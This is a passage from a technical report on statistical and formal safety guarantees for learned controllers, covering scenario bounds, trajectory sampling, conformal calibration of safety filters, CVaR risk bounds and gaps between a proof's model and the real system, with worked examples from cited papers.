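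If the trained function still fails on some trajectories, the program removes the working set and trains again on the rest. Every trajectory it removes counts towards k, so the bound is weak when the problem is hard. Rickard and colleagues use a sharper formula than the one above, but it depends on k in the same way.

### The ring: violating states and failing trajectories

A bound on the fraction of states that violate the inequality does not imply the same bound on the fraction of trajectories that pass through such states. Suppose the region is a disc of radius 1 with the target at its centre, and the inequality fails only on the ring between radius 0.5 and radius 0.501. The ring covers 0.501² − 0.5², or about 0.1 percent, of the disc, but every continuous trajectory from outside the ring to the centre crosses it.

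The behaviour of the state where the inequality fails depends on the system. Suppose the state moves straight towards the centre everywhere except inside the ring, where it moves outward. If V is the squared distance from the centre, the inequality fails only on the ring. But any trajectory that starts beyond the ring's outer edge stops at radius 0.501 and never reaches the target. These starting points make up 75 percent of the disc.

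Now suppose the state moves towards the centre everywhere, and the violations come from a flaw in V, which rises slightly as the state crosses the ring but falls along the rest of the way in. The violating states are the same as before, yet every trajectory converges. So the same 0.1 percent of violating states is compatible with a failure rate of 75 percent or of zero.

A tester who draws 13,809 uniform samples would expect about 14 to land in the ring. The Clopper–Pearson limit for 14 violations at β = 10⁻⁶ is 0.3 percent, which correctly bounds the fraction of states in violation but does not bound the 75 percent. If the ring were a hundred times thinner, all the samples would miss it with probability 0.87, and trajectories from outside would still get stuck.

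In discrete time a trajectory can jump over a thin ring, and one way to bound the probability of violation is to add up the risk at each step. If at every step the state's probability density is at most c times the sampling density, a trajectory of T steps meets a violating state with probability at most Tcε. For T = 100, c = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.1. But a good controller draws trajectories together, which makes c grow. In two dimensions, a controller that halves all distances at each step multiplies the density by 4 each time. After five steps c is 1,024, so cε is more than 1 and the bound gives no information.

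### Proven and sampled training on the same systems

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) trains networks for noisy continuous-time systems in two ways, one that ends in a proof and one that ends in a scenario bound on states. It uses a function V that must be nonnegative, at most 1 at every starting state and at least some number K at every unsafe state. Outside the goal and the unsafe set, V must also decrease in expectation. If V meets these conditions, the system reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/K.

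The first method trains on bounds over boxes of states, much as Kranzlmüller and colleagues did, so a loss of zero makes the network a certificate. The second method trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes all but its last layer, and then uses a scenario program to choose the last layer and K. The program is convex because V is linear in the last layer's weights. The theorem applies only if the frozen layers were not trained on the scenario program's samples.

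The times below are for checking a given controller. The scenario runs used a million samples and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. Geometric Brownian motion is a standard random process whose noise depends on the state.

| System | State variables | Time, proven bounds | Time, scenario program | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 423 s | 30 s | 0.000056 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 14 s | 92 s | 0.00013 |
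| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | 640 s | 93 s | 0.00013 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | 4,241 s | 31 s | 0.000056 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | 114,282 s | 31 s | 0.000056 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 10 | not attempted | 94 s | 0.00013 |

The proof takes 14 seconds with two state variables and 32 hours with five, while the scenario program's time does not grow with dimension. Adjusting the last layer was necessary because in every case the network from ordinary training violated a condition on at least one sample.

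The proven certificates guarantee that the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.95, the target Kong and colleagues had set. The scenario programs gave values of 0.997 and above, but these are measured surrogates rather than proven bounds. They come from the formula 1 − 1/K, which requires the conditions to hold at every state, while the scenario theorem allows them to fail on a fraction ε of states. Kong and colleagues state that the reach-avoid probability follows only if the conditions also hold on this exceptional set.

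As in the earlier six-dimensional example, a set with a small volume can still be wide. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 2, a ball that fills a fraction 0.00013 of the volume has radius 0.74, so it could easily lie across the path to the goal.

### Sampling whole trajectories

Sampling whole trajectories gives a direct bound on the probability that a trajectory fails. One draws N starting states from the distribution of interest, runs the closed loop from each for T steps, and counts the runs that fail. The zero-failure and Clopper–Pearson bounds apply unchanged, with failed runs counted instead of states that violate the inequality. If the system is noisy, disturbances are also sampled separately for each run. In the version of the ring where trajectories get stuck, three out of four long runs would fail, so a handful of runs would expose the problem.

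The resulting bound covers a new run with the same starting distribution, closed loop and noise, up to step T but no further. It is an average over starting states, so a bound of 0.001 allows a small set of starts from which the system always fails. It also applies to each run separately. If every run fails with probability 0.001, a thousand independent runs all succeed with probability only 0.37.

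Rickard and colleagues also learn a function along with the bound. For safety over T steps, the function must be at most zero at the starting states and positive at the unsafe ones. It may rise along a trajectory, but each step's rise must be less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value at a starting state and its lowest value at an unsafe one, so a trajectory that meets this condition can't reach an unsafe state within T steps. They check this last condition only along the sampled trajectories, and their bound limits the probability that a new trajectory breaks it. They call the result a certificate, but in this report's terms it is a candidate.

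With 1,000 trajectories and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵, averaged over five repetitions, they compared this bound with one from simply counting failed runs:

| Task | With a learned function | Counting failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 2 state variables | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Avoid an unsafe set, 2 state variables | 0.052 | 0.018 |
| Reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe set, 2 state variables | 0.037 | 0.018 |
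| Avoid an unsafe set, 8 state variables | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Avoid a larger unsafe set that some trajectories enter, 2 state variables | 0.388 | 0.042 |

Counting gave the tighter bound every time. It was also much faster on the two-variable tasks, taking a few seconds compared with two to six hours for training. For the eight-variable system, training took only 0.3 seconds, because the trajectories were easy to separate from the unsafe set and the program had little to discard. Training time here evidently depended more on the difficulty of the task than on its dimension. In the last row, about 1.1 percent of new trajectories entered the unsafe set, so the bound of 0.388 is very loose. It is loose because the program had to discard many trajectories to find a function that fitted the rest.

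Even the bounds in the counting column are higher than necessary, because their formula divides β by N. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit is valid for a property fixed in advance. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, an earlier version of the work, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) found that this limit gives 0.011 instead of 0.018.

For someone who only wants to know how often the system fails, the learned function adds computation and loosens the bound. Its advocates value it for other reasons, chiefly as a step towards designing controllers. Their implementation also leaves a gap in the guarantee, because the program checks the conditions on the starting and unsafe sets only at a dense grid of points instead of proving them. These conditions don't involve the dynamics, and the network's formula is known, so a verifier could prove them.

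Rickard and colleagues also compared their method with an older one that samples pairs of a state and its successor and uses Lipschitz constants to bound the worst case with high confidence. On a model of an electric motor with two state variables, the older method needed 257,149 pairs for 99 percent confidence that the system is always safe. The new one used 1,000 trajectories to show, with the same confidence, that at most about 1 percent of trajectories are unsafe. The saving is smaller than the difference between these counts, because the second claim is weaker and a trajectory of T steps contains T pairs. The case for sampling trajectories is stronger with four state variables, where even 10¹⁹ pairs gave the older method a confidence of only about 10⁻³⁰, while 1,000 trajectories bounded the probability of an unsafe trajectory at 0.02 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵.

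### Between the recorded times

A tester can record a continuous-time run only at separate moments, and may miss a violation that occurs between them. In the harmless version of the ring, the state approaches the centre at a speed equal to its distance from it, and crosses the ring in 0.002 time units. If the tester records the state every 0.1 units, only about 2 percent of runs include a recorded state in the ring.

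Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, deal with this by requiring a margin. Let t be the longest time between records, M_f the system's top speed and M_B the largest gradient of the barrier function B. Let L_f and L_B be Lipschitz constants for the velocity and for the gradient of B. Between records the state moves a distance of at most M_f·t. The rate of change of B is the product of its gradient and the velocity, so it varies by at most M_B·L_f + M_f·L_B per unit of distance. If the average rate between records stays below the permitted limit by at least

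t·M_f(M_B·L_f + M_f·L_B),

then the actual rate stays below the limit throughout.

On a jet-engine model with two state variables, 1,000 trajectories gave a bound of 0.015 on the probability of violation, with 99 percent confidence. The bound covers the whole continuous trajectory, but only if the Lipschitz constants are valid. Rickard and colleagues estimated them from data in this experiment, and such estimates can be too low.

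### Unknown disturbances

In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) study systems whose equations of motion are known but whose noise distribution is not. They sample only the disturbances and look for a polynomial h that is positive only inside the safe set. For each sampled disturbance, they require h to remain positive after one step from any state where it is positive. They use sum-of-squares methods to prove this for all such states at once, so the only remaining uncertainty is about disturbances they didn't sample.

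The problem is convex in its unknowns, the m coefficients of h, so the scenario approach applies. With (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m) samples, we have confidence 1 − β that a new disturbance breaks the condition with probability at most ε. Disturbances at different steps are independent, so from any state where h is positive, the system stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.951 over five steps but weakens to 0.37 over 100. Guaranteeing 0.99 over 1,000 steps would require ε = 0.00001, which takes about 4.4 million samples for 15 coefficients and 99.9 percent confidence.

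This guarantee extends to several steps because a single draw of the samples makes it hold for all states at once. Wu and colleagues also derive a weaker bound that holds for each state separately, based on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of functions is. If a bound holds with 99.9 percent confidence at each of 1,000 states and the errors are independent, at least one of the 1,000 bounds is false with probability 0.63, and a trajectory may reach a state where the bound is false. For a polynomial with 15 coefficients, ε = 0.01 and 99.9 percent confidence, the VC bound also needs about 66,400 samples, compared with 4,382 for the scenario bound. Wu and colleagues suspect that some earlier work on noisy systems makes a related mistake by applying a bound valid for one fixed function to a function chosen using the data.

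In Wu and colleagues' first example, which has two state variables, the states where h is positive filled 65 percent of the safe set for ε = 0.01 and 86 percent for ε = 0.5. A method that allows for every possible disturbance found no such region with polynomials of degree four, and one filling 45 percent of the safe set with degree eight. For a jet engine with large disturbances, the scenario method found no such region for any ε up to 0.99, because it requires the system to withstand every sampled disturbance, however unlikely, and none of the polynomials tried met that requirement. Wu and colleagues then used a stochastic barrier function, which has to satisfy its condition only on average over the disturbances. This worked, but it bounds the risk for only one step, and for each state separately.

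### Very rare failures

All these bounds require a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, which makes some requirements impractical to verify by sampling. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in 10⁹ flight hours. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, it survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−λt). To show with 95 percent confidence that λ is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester needs about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

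Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded from calculations that testing cannot establish the low failure rates required of life-critical software. They also considered using redundant programs. Two programs that each fail on one input in 100,000 would fail together on one in 10 billion if their failures were independent. But separately written programs may share mistakes, and showing by experiment that they don't takes about as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly.

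Simulating 3 × 10⁹ hours of operation takes about 12 days on 10,000 processors if each runs a thousand times faster than real time, but the resulting bound applies to the simulated system. If the real system encounters a dangerous condition that the simulator lacks even once in a million hours, the simulated result can't support a claim of 10⁻⁹ violations per hour.

If all failure rates seem equally likely before testing, t hours without a failure give only an even chance of surviving another t hours. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) instead starts from a probability that the software has no faults. If that probability is 0.9, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is at least 0.974, whatever the failure rate would be if there were a fault. The chance of surviving the next 10t hours is at least 0.927,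 and over any period it is at least 0.9. The initial 0.9 has to rest on evidence other than those test hours, such as a proof together with good reasons to believe its assumptions.

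## Calibrated risk metrics

Many learned controllers act on a risk score that they compute while running, such as the predicted probability of a collision. A safety filter, for example, lets the ordinary controller act until the score crosses a threshold, then hands control to a cautious backup. The score usually comes from a trained network and may be badly wrong. To calibrate it, engineers need held-out runs, which were not used to train the network. They compare the scores with what happened in those runs and set the threshold so that the rate of a particular error meets a stated level.

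### From held-out runs to a threshold

The usual method is conformal prediction. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and a robot needs to know how much room to leave around the prediction. Let the score of a run be the prediction error in metres, and let α be the error rate the engineer will tolerate. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the scores of n held-out runs.
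2. Let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold q. If k is larger than n, which happens when n < (1 − α)/α, there are too few runs for a finite threshold.

A new run then has a score of at most q with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is called the coverage.

The proof needs only that the n + 1 scores, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at most q exactly when its rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n + 1), and this is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise the coverage. The guarantee holds however bad the network is, although a bad network leads to a large q.

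### Coverage for a single calibration set

The probability in this proof, known as marginal coverage, is an average over calibration sets as well as new runs. But an engineer normally collects one calibration set and keeps using it, and some sets give a threshold that is too low.

Let q be the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, and let the coverage F(q) be the probability that a new score is at most q. If the scores are independent and share a continuous distribution, F turns the calibration scores into n independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and F(q) is the k-th smallest of them. The coverage therefore follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90 and the distribution is Beta(90, 10), which has mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.03. About 46 percent of calibration sets give coverage below 0.90, and 6 percent below 0.85.

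A larger k gives a stronger guarantee for a fixed calibration set. With confidence 1 − β over the draw of that set, the threshold covers a new run with probability at least 1 − α. This holds when the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate, given n − k failures in n runs, is at most α. Setting k = n gives the zero-failure bound. For 99 runs, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, k rises from 90 to 95.

### Cruise control with unpredictable braking

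*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds this kind of confidence into the definition of a barrier function, because random samples cannot certify one exactly. Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, apply the idea to a car that follows another. The follower doesn't know how hard the lead car will brake. If the braking never exceeds q, limiting the follower's acceleration is enough to satisfy the barrier condition, so they calibrate q on 10,000 sampled accelerations.

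They require that a car in a safe state stay safe for ten steps with probability at least 0.8, and that this hold with confidence 0.85. Braking may then exceed q with probability at most 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 0.022, at each step. To get the confidence, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which replaces the level 1 − α in the conformal formula by

1 − α + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)).

Here the level rises from 0.978 to 0.992. This rule is simpler than the Clopper–Pearson one but needs more data. For 99 runs, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, it would raise the level above 1 and so give no threshold.

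Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps, each trial with its own calibration set. A trial passed if the car stayed safe in at least 80 percent of the ten-step windows that began in a safe state, and 85 percent of trials were required to pass. With the raised threshold, 99.97 percent passed, compared with 52.23 percent with the ordinary conformal threshold. The raised threshold increased the average q from 1.56 to 2.10 m/s², still far below the hardest braking in the simulation, 8 m/s².

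The 52 percent figure makes the ordinary threshold look worse than it is. With 10,000 calibration samples, the true probability of braking beyond q is between about 1.9 and 2.5 percent for nearly every calibration set, close to the target of 2.2 percent. It exceeds the target about half the time, and the limited length of each trial adds further variation.

The guarantee is also narrow. Ten steps last a tenth of a second. The simulated lead car draws a new, independent acceleration at each step, whereas a real driver who brakes hard keeps braking. Lee and colleagues state that the guarantee does not directly cover dependence between successive accelerations, or a change in how lead cars behave.

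### A robot that may spill rice

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a calibrated filter on a real robot arm. The arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and must not spill more than five grains. A trained network predicts the probability that a planned motion will cause a spill, and the filter allows the motion only if this probability is below a threshold. One version of the network uses only camera images, and the other also uses a touch sensor on the robot's finger. Before calibration, the camera-only network predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the motions that caused a spill.

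Kim and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 50 runs that ended in a spill, with a target of allowing at most 12 percent of such motions. This gives k = 45, so five of the 50 calibration spills would have passed the filter. They then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one:

| Sensors | Threshold | Spills, full bottle | Pours allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
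| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

The observed rate of 14 percent comes from seven spills in 50 trials. Its 95 percent interval is 6 to 27 percent, so the result is consistent with the target but also with a rate twice as high. Even without this test noise, a single set of 50 calibration runs leaves the true rate uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points.

Calibration brought both filters close to the target, even though one network was much worse at predicting spills. To get there, the camera-only filter blocked most of the harmless pours. The 12 percent applies only to motions that would cause a spill, so the overall spill rate depends on how often the bottle is full.

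### Rare conditions and long runs

Like the bounds on trajectory failures, coverage is an average and can hide a rare condition in which the threshold always fails. Suppose 5 percent of runs take place in fog, where the prediction error always exceeds q. If q covers 95 percent of the other runs, the overall coverage is still 0.90. Engineers can calibrate separately for fog, but they have to identify the condition in advance and collect enough runs in it, at least nine for α = 0.1 and 999 for α = 0.001. Even then the guarantee is an average over foggy runs.

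A guarantee for each step also weakens over a long run, as the bounds for unknown disturbances did. Successive states of one run are also not exchangeable. The usual remedy is to score each run once, at its worst moment.

Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, do this for a system whose dynamics f they know only through a learned model f̂. The score of a run is the largest difference between f and f̂ at any time in its T seconds. They add the resulting threshold q to the Lyapunov condition as a margin:

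∇V(x)·f̂(x, u) + ‖∇V(x)‖q ≤ −cV(x).

If the model error stays within q throughout a run, V falls at least as fast as e^(−ct). With probability at least 1 − α, V falls at this rate for the whole run. A pendulum test used α = 0.1, T = 5 seconds and 30 random starting states. The controller with the margin kept V below the guaranteed curve, while the same design without the margin did not.

The calibrated q covers the model error, but the inequality must still hold at every state. For a car and for a cart balancing a pole, Hsu and Tsukamoto trained V or the barrier function on sampled states, so these functions are only candidate certificates. They suggest calibrating this error as well, by recording the largest violation of the inequality on each run of a second calibration set. The two error rates then add up, and the guarantee gets weaker. If the second threshold is r, the guarantee only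 ensures that V falls to about r/c instead of zero.

### When the controller changes the data

A calibrated threshold can change the runs it applies to. In Hsu and Tsukamoto's method, the threshold q depends on the calibration runs and the new controller depends on q, so its runs may visit different states. They assume the scores remain exchangeable anyway.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, provide an experiment in which this assumption is doubtful. A simulated car overtakes one vehicle while avoiding another. They trained five filters, each with a value function that predicts how safe the car will be if the backup takes over. The score is the amount by which this function overestimates what the backup achieves. They calibrated each filter at 10,000 states with α = 0.06, and it hands over control when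 the predicted value minus q is zero or less. The table shows how often the car collided or left the road in 50 trials per filter:

| Filter | q | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |

Without a filter, the violation rate was 46 percent. The 22 percent rate doesn't contradict the conformal theorem, because the 6 percent target was for errors in the predicted value, not for violations, and a trial may involve up to 200 decisions. A larger q makes the filter hand control to the backup earlier, often in states where the backup seldom had to act during training. Tabbara and colleagues think this made filter 2 worse.

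Violations rise with q in the table, which fits their explanation, but the experiment can't distinguish that explanation from a simpler one. A large q means that the value function was inaccurate to begin with, and the same training produced the backup.

They address this by freezing the finished filter and testing it on whole trajectories. The test runs use the final threshold, so they include its effect on the states the car visits. Two failures in 50 trials, for example, give a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 12 percent on the failure rate. Their theorem wrongly treats the safety probability of a fixed filter as a random quantity with a Beta distribution, but the lower 5 percent point of that distribution matches the Clopper–Pearson limit.

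Other people may also react to the controller. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call this an endogenous distribution shift and respond by repeatedly deploying the controller, collecting new runs and computing a new threshold. Suppose that when a robot leaves a margin of q metres, others change their behaviour so that it needs a margin of 1 + 0.5q. Starting from zero, the margins are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. Each of these margins is too small for the behaviour it causes, but at 2 metres the margin needed equals the margin used. If the needed margin is instead 1 + 1.2q, the sequence grows without limit.

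Their convergence theorem requires the product of two sensitivities to be below 1. The first is how strongly behaviour responds to the threshold, and the second is how strongly the threshold responds to a change in behaviour. They argue that the second is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but it can be far larger. For example, if the prediction error is zero in 90 percent of runs and one metre in the rest, the threshold for α = 0.1 is zero. If the error rises to one metre in another 0.1 percent of runs, the threshold rises to one metre too. In simulations with two and three agents, recalibration improved success rates by up to 9.6 percent over other conformal methods.

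### When deployment differs from calibration

Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the controller. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives traffic density, visibility and social norms as examples, and points out that a guarantee based on the old data may no longer hold. Robust conformal prediction allows for a limited change. In a simple version, the engineer assumes that no event's probability differs by more than ρ between calibration and deployment. Calibrating at α − ρ then keeps the error rate at or below α. For α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.04, the engineer calibrates at 0.06. If ρ is 0.1 or more for the same α, this method gives no finite threshold.

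The calibration data can't be used to estimate ρ, because they contain nothing about deployment. When the engineer causes the shift between calibration and deployment, it may be possible to bound it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) bounds the worst shift that a controller update could cause, and uses that bound to carry a guarantee from the old controller to the new one.

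Another approach is to recalibrate during operation and give recent data more weight. The guaranteed coverage is then 1 − α minus a penalty that depends on how much the distribution has changed, and the size of that change is usually unknown. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to bound the error of a learned model of disturbances such as wind. The target coverage in simulation was 60 percent because a higher target made the controller too cautious at the start. With the paper's less cautious error measure, observed coverage ranged from 57 to 82 percent across settings. It tended to be too low for about the first ten seconds, while there was little data.

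The simulated robot never collided in ten trials per setting. Calibration alone can't explain this, since in some settings the bound was wrong about 40 percent of the time. The barrier condition probably had enough margin to prevent collisions despite these errors.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the error level itself. At step t, their filter uses the 1 − αₜ quantile of past scores as its threshold. It then sets

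αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − eₜ),

where λ is a small step size and eₜ is 1 if the latest score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise. Each error lowers αₜ and makes the filter more cautious. If αₜ falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite and the backup takes over, so no further error can occur until αₜ recovers. This means αₜ never drops below −λ, and adding up the updates shows that the average error over T steps is at most

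α + (α₁ + λ)/(λT).

With α = α₁ = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the average after 1,000 steps is at most 0.056. The proof doesn't require exchangeability or any limit on how conditions change.

The average can still hide a long run of errors. After 1,000 error-free steps, αₜ has risen to 0.55, and 58 errors in a row are then possible. An error is counted only when the learned safety value is lower than the filter's bound after the same network evaluates the next state. A network that is consistently wrong may therefore produce no counted errors while the system heads for a collision. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and do not certify the backup. In two simulated driving tasks, their filter caused fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold.

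Online calibration adjusts the controller as data arrive. Checking whether a candidate's inequality holds during operation requires sequential tests, covered in "Testing a candidate while the controller runs".

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for severity, whereas an error rate counts a scratch and a fatal crash equally. At level τ, CVaR is the mean cost over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. Value at risk is the cost at which that fraction begins.

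Suppose a run has a loss of 100 with probability 0.001 and no loss otherwise. The worst 5 percent of runs consists of 0.1 percent with a loss of 100 and 4.9 percent with no loss, so the CVaR at that level is 0.001 × 100/0.05 = 2. The value at risk at the same level is zero, and the worst-case loss is 100. The CVaR reaches 100 only when the tail fraction τ is 0.001 or less.

*Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses samples to bound both measures with a stated confidence, and builds a safety controller from the bounds. The CVaR bound needs a known limit on the variable. A standard bound for costs shows why. With 10,000 samples and 95 percent confidence, the true probability of exceeding any given cost is at most 0.012 higher than the sampled share. To be safe, the tester assumes that all of this extra probability falls on the largest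 possible cost. If ten samples cost 100, and 100 is the known maximum, the bound on the CVaR at 5 percent is about 26, although the true value is 2. A million samples with the same share of costly runs lower the bound to 4.4.

Samples cannot give a finite upper bound on CVaR unless the maximum loss is known. An outcome with a loss of one billion and a probability of one in a million adds 20,000 to the CVaR at 5 percent, but there is a 0.99 probability that 10,000 samples don't contain it.

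A tester can also assume a shape for the distribution. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) computes the CVaR of a predicted risk from a formula for normal distributions. It uses several trained networks and requires the highest prediction to stay below a limit. The formula is fast, but the result depends on the assumed shape of the tail. At the 0.1 percent level, the two-valued cost above has a CVaR of 100, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a CVaR of about 11.

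CVaR can also limit the probability of a violation. Suppose a quantity is positive when the system breaks a safety constraint. If its CVaR at 5 percent is zero or less, at most 5 percent of runs break the constraint, because otherwise the worst 5 percent of values would all be positive, and so would the CVaR. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) shows that if the quantity has a lower limit, a negative CVaR keeps the violation probability strictly below the chosen percentage. For example, if the quantity never falls below −10 and its CVaR at 5 percent is −2, at most 4 percent of runs can break the constraint.

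This conclusion requires the true CVaR, but an optimiser works with an estimate from its training samples. The Bayesian method therefore tests each proposed controller on a fresh validation set and divides the permitted error among the attempts. The resulting bound on the violation probability holds even if the optimiser's CVaR estimate was poor.

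## What a proof leaves out: model, specification and computed network

A certificate is a theorem about a model, a controller and a set of conditions, all written as formulas. The real system differs from the model, the processor rounds the controller's arithmetic, and an engineer may have written the wrong conditions. The verifier can also have bugs. A proof therefore applies to the real system only under further assumptions, some of which rest on measurements.

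### Error in the model

Suppose the model predicts the next state f(x), but the real system moves to a state up to e away. If V has Lipschitz constant L, its value at the real next state is at most V(f(x)) + Le. The real slack is at least m − Le, where m is the smallest slack the verifier proved. A barrier function therefore remains valid despite the error if m ≥ Le, and a Lyapunov function does if m > Le. The constant L must be valid wherever the real next state might be.

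For the closed-loop model f(x) = 0.8x − 0.1x³ and V(x) = x², V falls by at least 0.0998 in one step from any state between 0.5 and 1. The slope of V is at most 2 in magnitude between −1 and 1, so V still falls if the actual next state differs from the model's prediction by up to 0.0499. For example, the model predicts a next state of 0.3875 from x = 0.5. If the system moves to 0.437 instead, V falls from 0.25 to 0.191.

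The error a certificate tolerates is the ratio m/L, so the slack m alone does not determine it. Multiplying V by 100 raises the slack to 9.98, but it also raises L to 200, and the tolerated error is still 0.0499.

The slack shrinks to zero near the target, so any fixed error eventually exceeds what the slack can absorb. Suppose every real step in the example lands 0.02 to the right of the prediction. The system then comes to rest near 0.0995 instead of zero. With e = 0.02 and L = 2, the slack exceeds Le only when x is more than about 0.33 from zero, so this argument proves only that the system ends up within about 0.33 of the target. This bound is loose because V is much flatter near zero than L = 2 suggests.

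Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build model error into the Lyapunov condition. Their systems move with velocity f(x, u) + Gd, where the matrix G is known and d is an unknown disturbance. The size of d is at most ε(x), a known function of the state. At every state at least a distance μ from the target, they require

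∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)G‖ε(x) ≤ −ω(x),

where ω is positive away from the target. The second term on the left is the fastest that a disturbance of the permitted size can raise V.

Trajectories that start close enough then end up near the target, though not necessarily within μ. With V = x₁² + 4x₂², V can be as large as 4μ² at distance μ. The sublevel set V ≤ 4μ² extends to distance 2μ, so the theorem guarantees a final distance of at most 2μ.

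An error bound that shrinks near the target can preserve full convergence. In the one-dimensional example, if the error is at most a tenth of the current state's distance from zero, the next state is at most 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 times as far from zero as the current one. The system therefore converges to zero.

### Where the error bound comes from

The proof assumes the error bound, which engineers often have to measure by running the machine and comparing its next states with the model's predictions.

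Suppose the largest error in 1,000 independent transitions is 0.03. In the example, an error of this size uses up 0.06, which is less than the slack of 0.0998. Like the sampled slack, however, the largest measured error is an optimistic estimate. With 95 percent confidence, at most 0.3 percent of transitions drawn in the same way have a larger error, but this puts no limit on how large those errors are. For example, an error that moves the system 0.15 too far to the right from x = 0.5 would raise V from 0.25 to 0.289.

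The proof still shows that V is a certificate for every system within 0.03 of the model. The claim that the machine is one of those systems rests on measurement, and the guarantee for the machine is no stronger than that claim. Hsu and Tsukamoto's calibrated margin makes this dependence explicit by giving the error bound a stated failure rate.

Sometimes even the model in the proof approximates another model. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark on Lyapunov stability for a planar quadrotor. The verifiers receive a small neural network trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations, instead of the equations themselves, so they do not have to handle trigonometric functions. A proof on this benchmark applies to the approximating network. Extending it to the equations would require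 bounding the approximation error over the whole region, which a verifier could do because both formulas are known. Extending it to a real quadrotor, with air drag and a draining battery, would also require measurements.

Sensor errors also reduce the slack, because the controller acts on a slightly wrong state. The effect is larger when the controller's output changes sharply with the state. With a Lipschitz constant of about 10,000, as in the pendulum example of Hsieh and colleagues, a sensor error of 0.001 could change the acceleration by as much as 10.

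### A controller that does not hold the target

Lyapunov's theorem applies to an equilibrium of the closed loop, so at the target state the controller must output exactly the action that keeps the system there. Li and colleagues found that two earlier methods for continuous-time systems did not meet this requirement.

One was a method by Wang and Fazlyab. Li and colleagues tested the trained controllers that came with its public code and found that none of them held its system at the target. One controller is for a double integrator, which is like a mass on a frictionless track. The state is the position and velocity, and the action is the acceleration. When the mass is at rest at the target, the correct action is 0, but the controller outputs 0.3733 and the mass moves away. The controller for the Van der Pol oscillator outputs −0.0633 at the target, where it should also output 0.

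For example, suppose the controller is u = 0.3733 − x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ is the position, x₂ is the velocity and the last two coefficients are invented. The closed loop is stable, but it settles at position 0.3733 instead of 0. The slack at that state is zero, so a sound verifier would reject every candidate on a region that includes it. But the verifier never checks that state if the proof excludes a neighbourhood of the target large enough to contain it.

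Checking the inequality at the target doesn't show that the closed loop rests there either. A smooth V has its minimum at the target, so its gradient and the slack are both zero whatever the controller does. The resting condition needs a separate check.

In the other method, by Chang and colleagues, the fault affected only the code for a path-following vehicle. The code used a network without bias terms, which always outputs zero at the target. This is correct for their pendulum, which needs no torque when it is balanced, but a vehicle on a circular path has to keep its wheels turned even when it is exactly on course.

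Li and colleagues avoid the problem through the design of the controller:

u(x) = c·tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c)).

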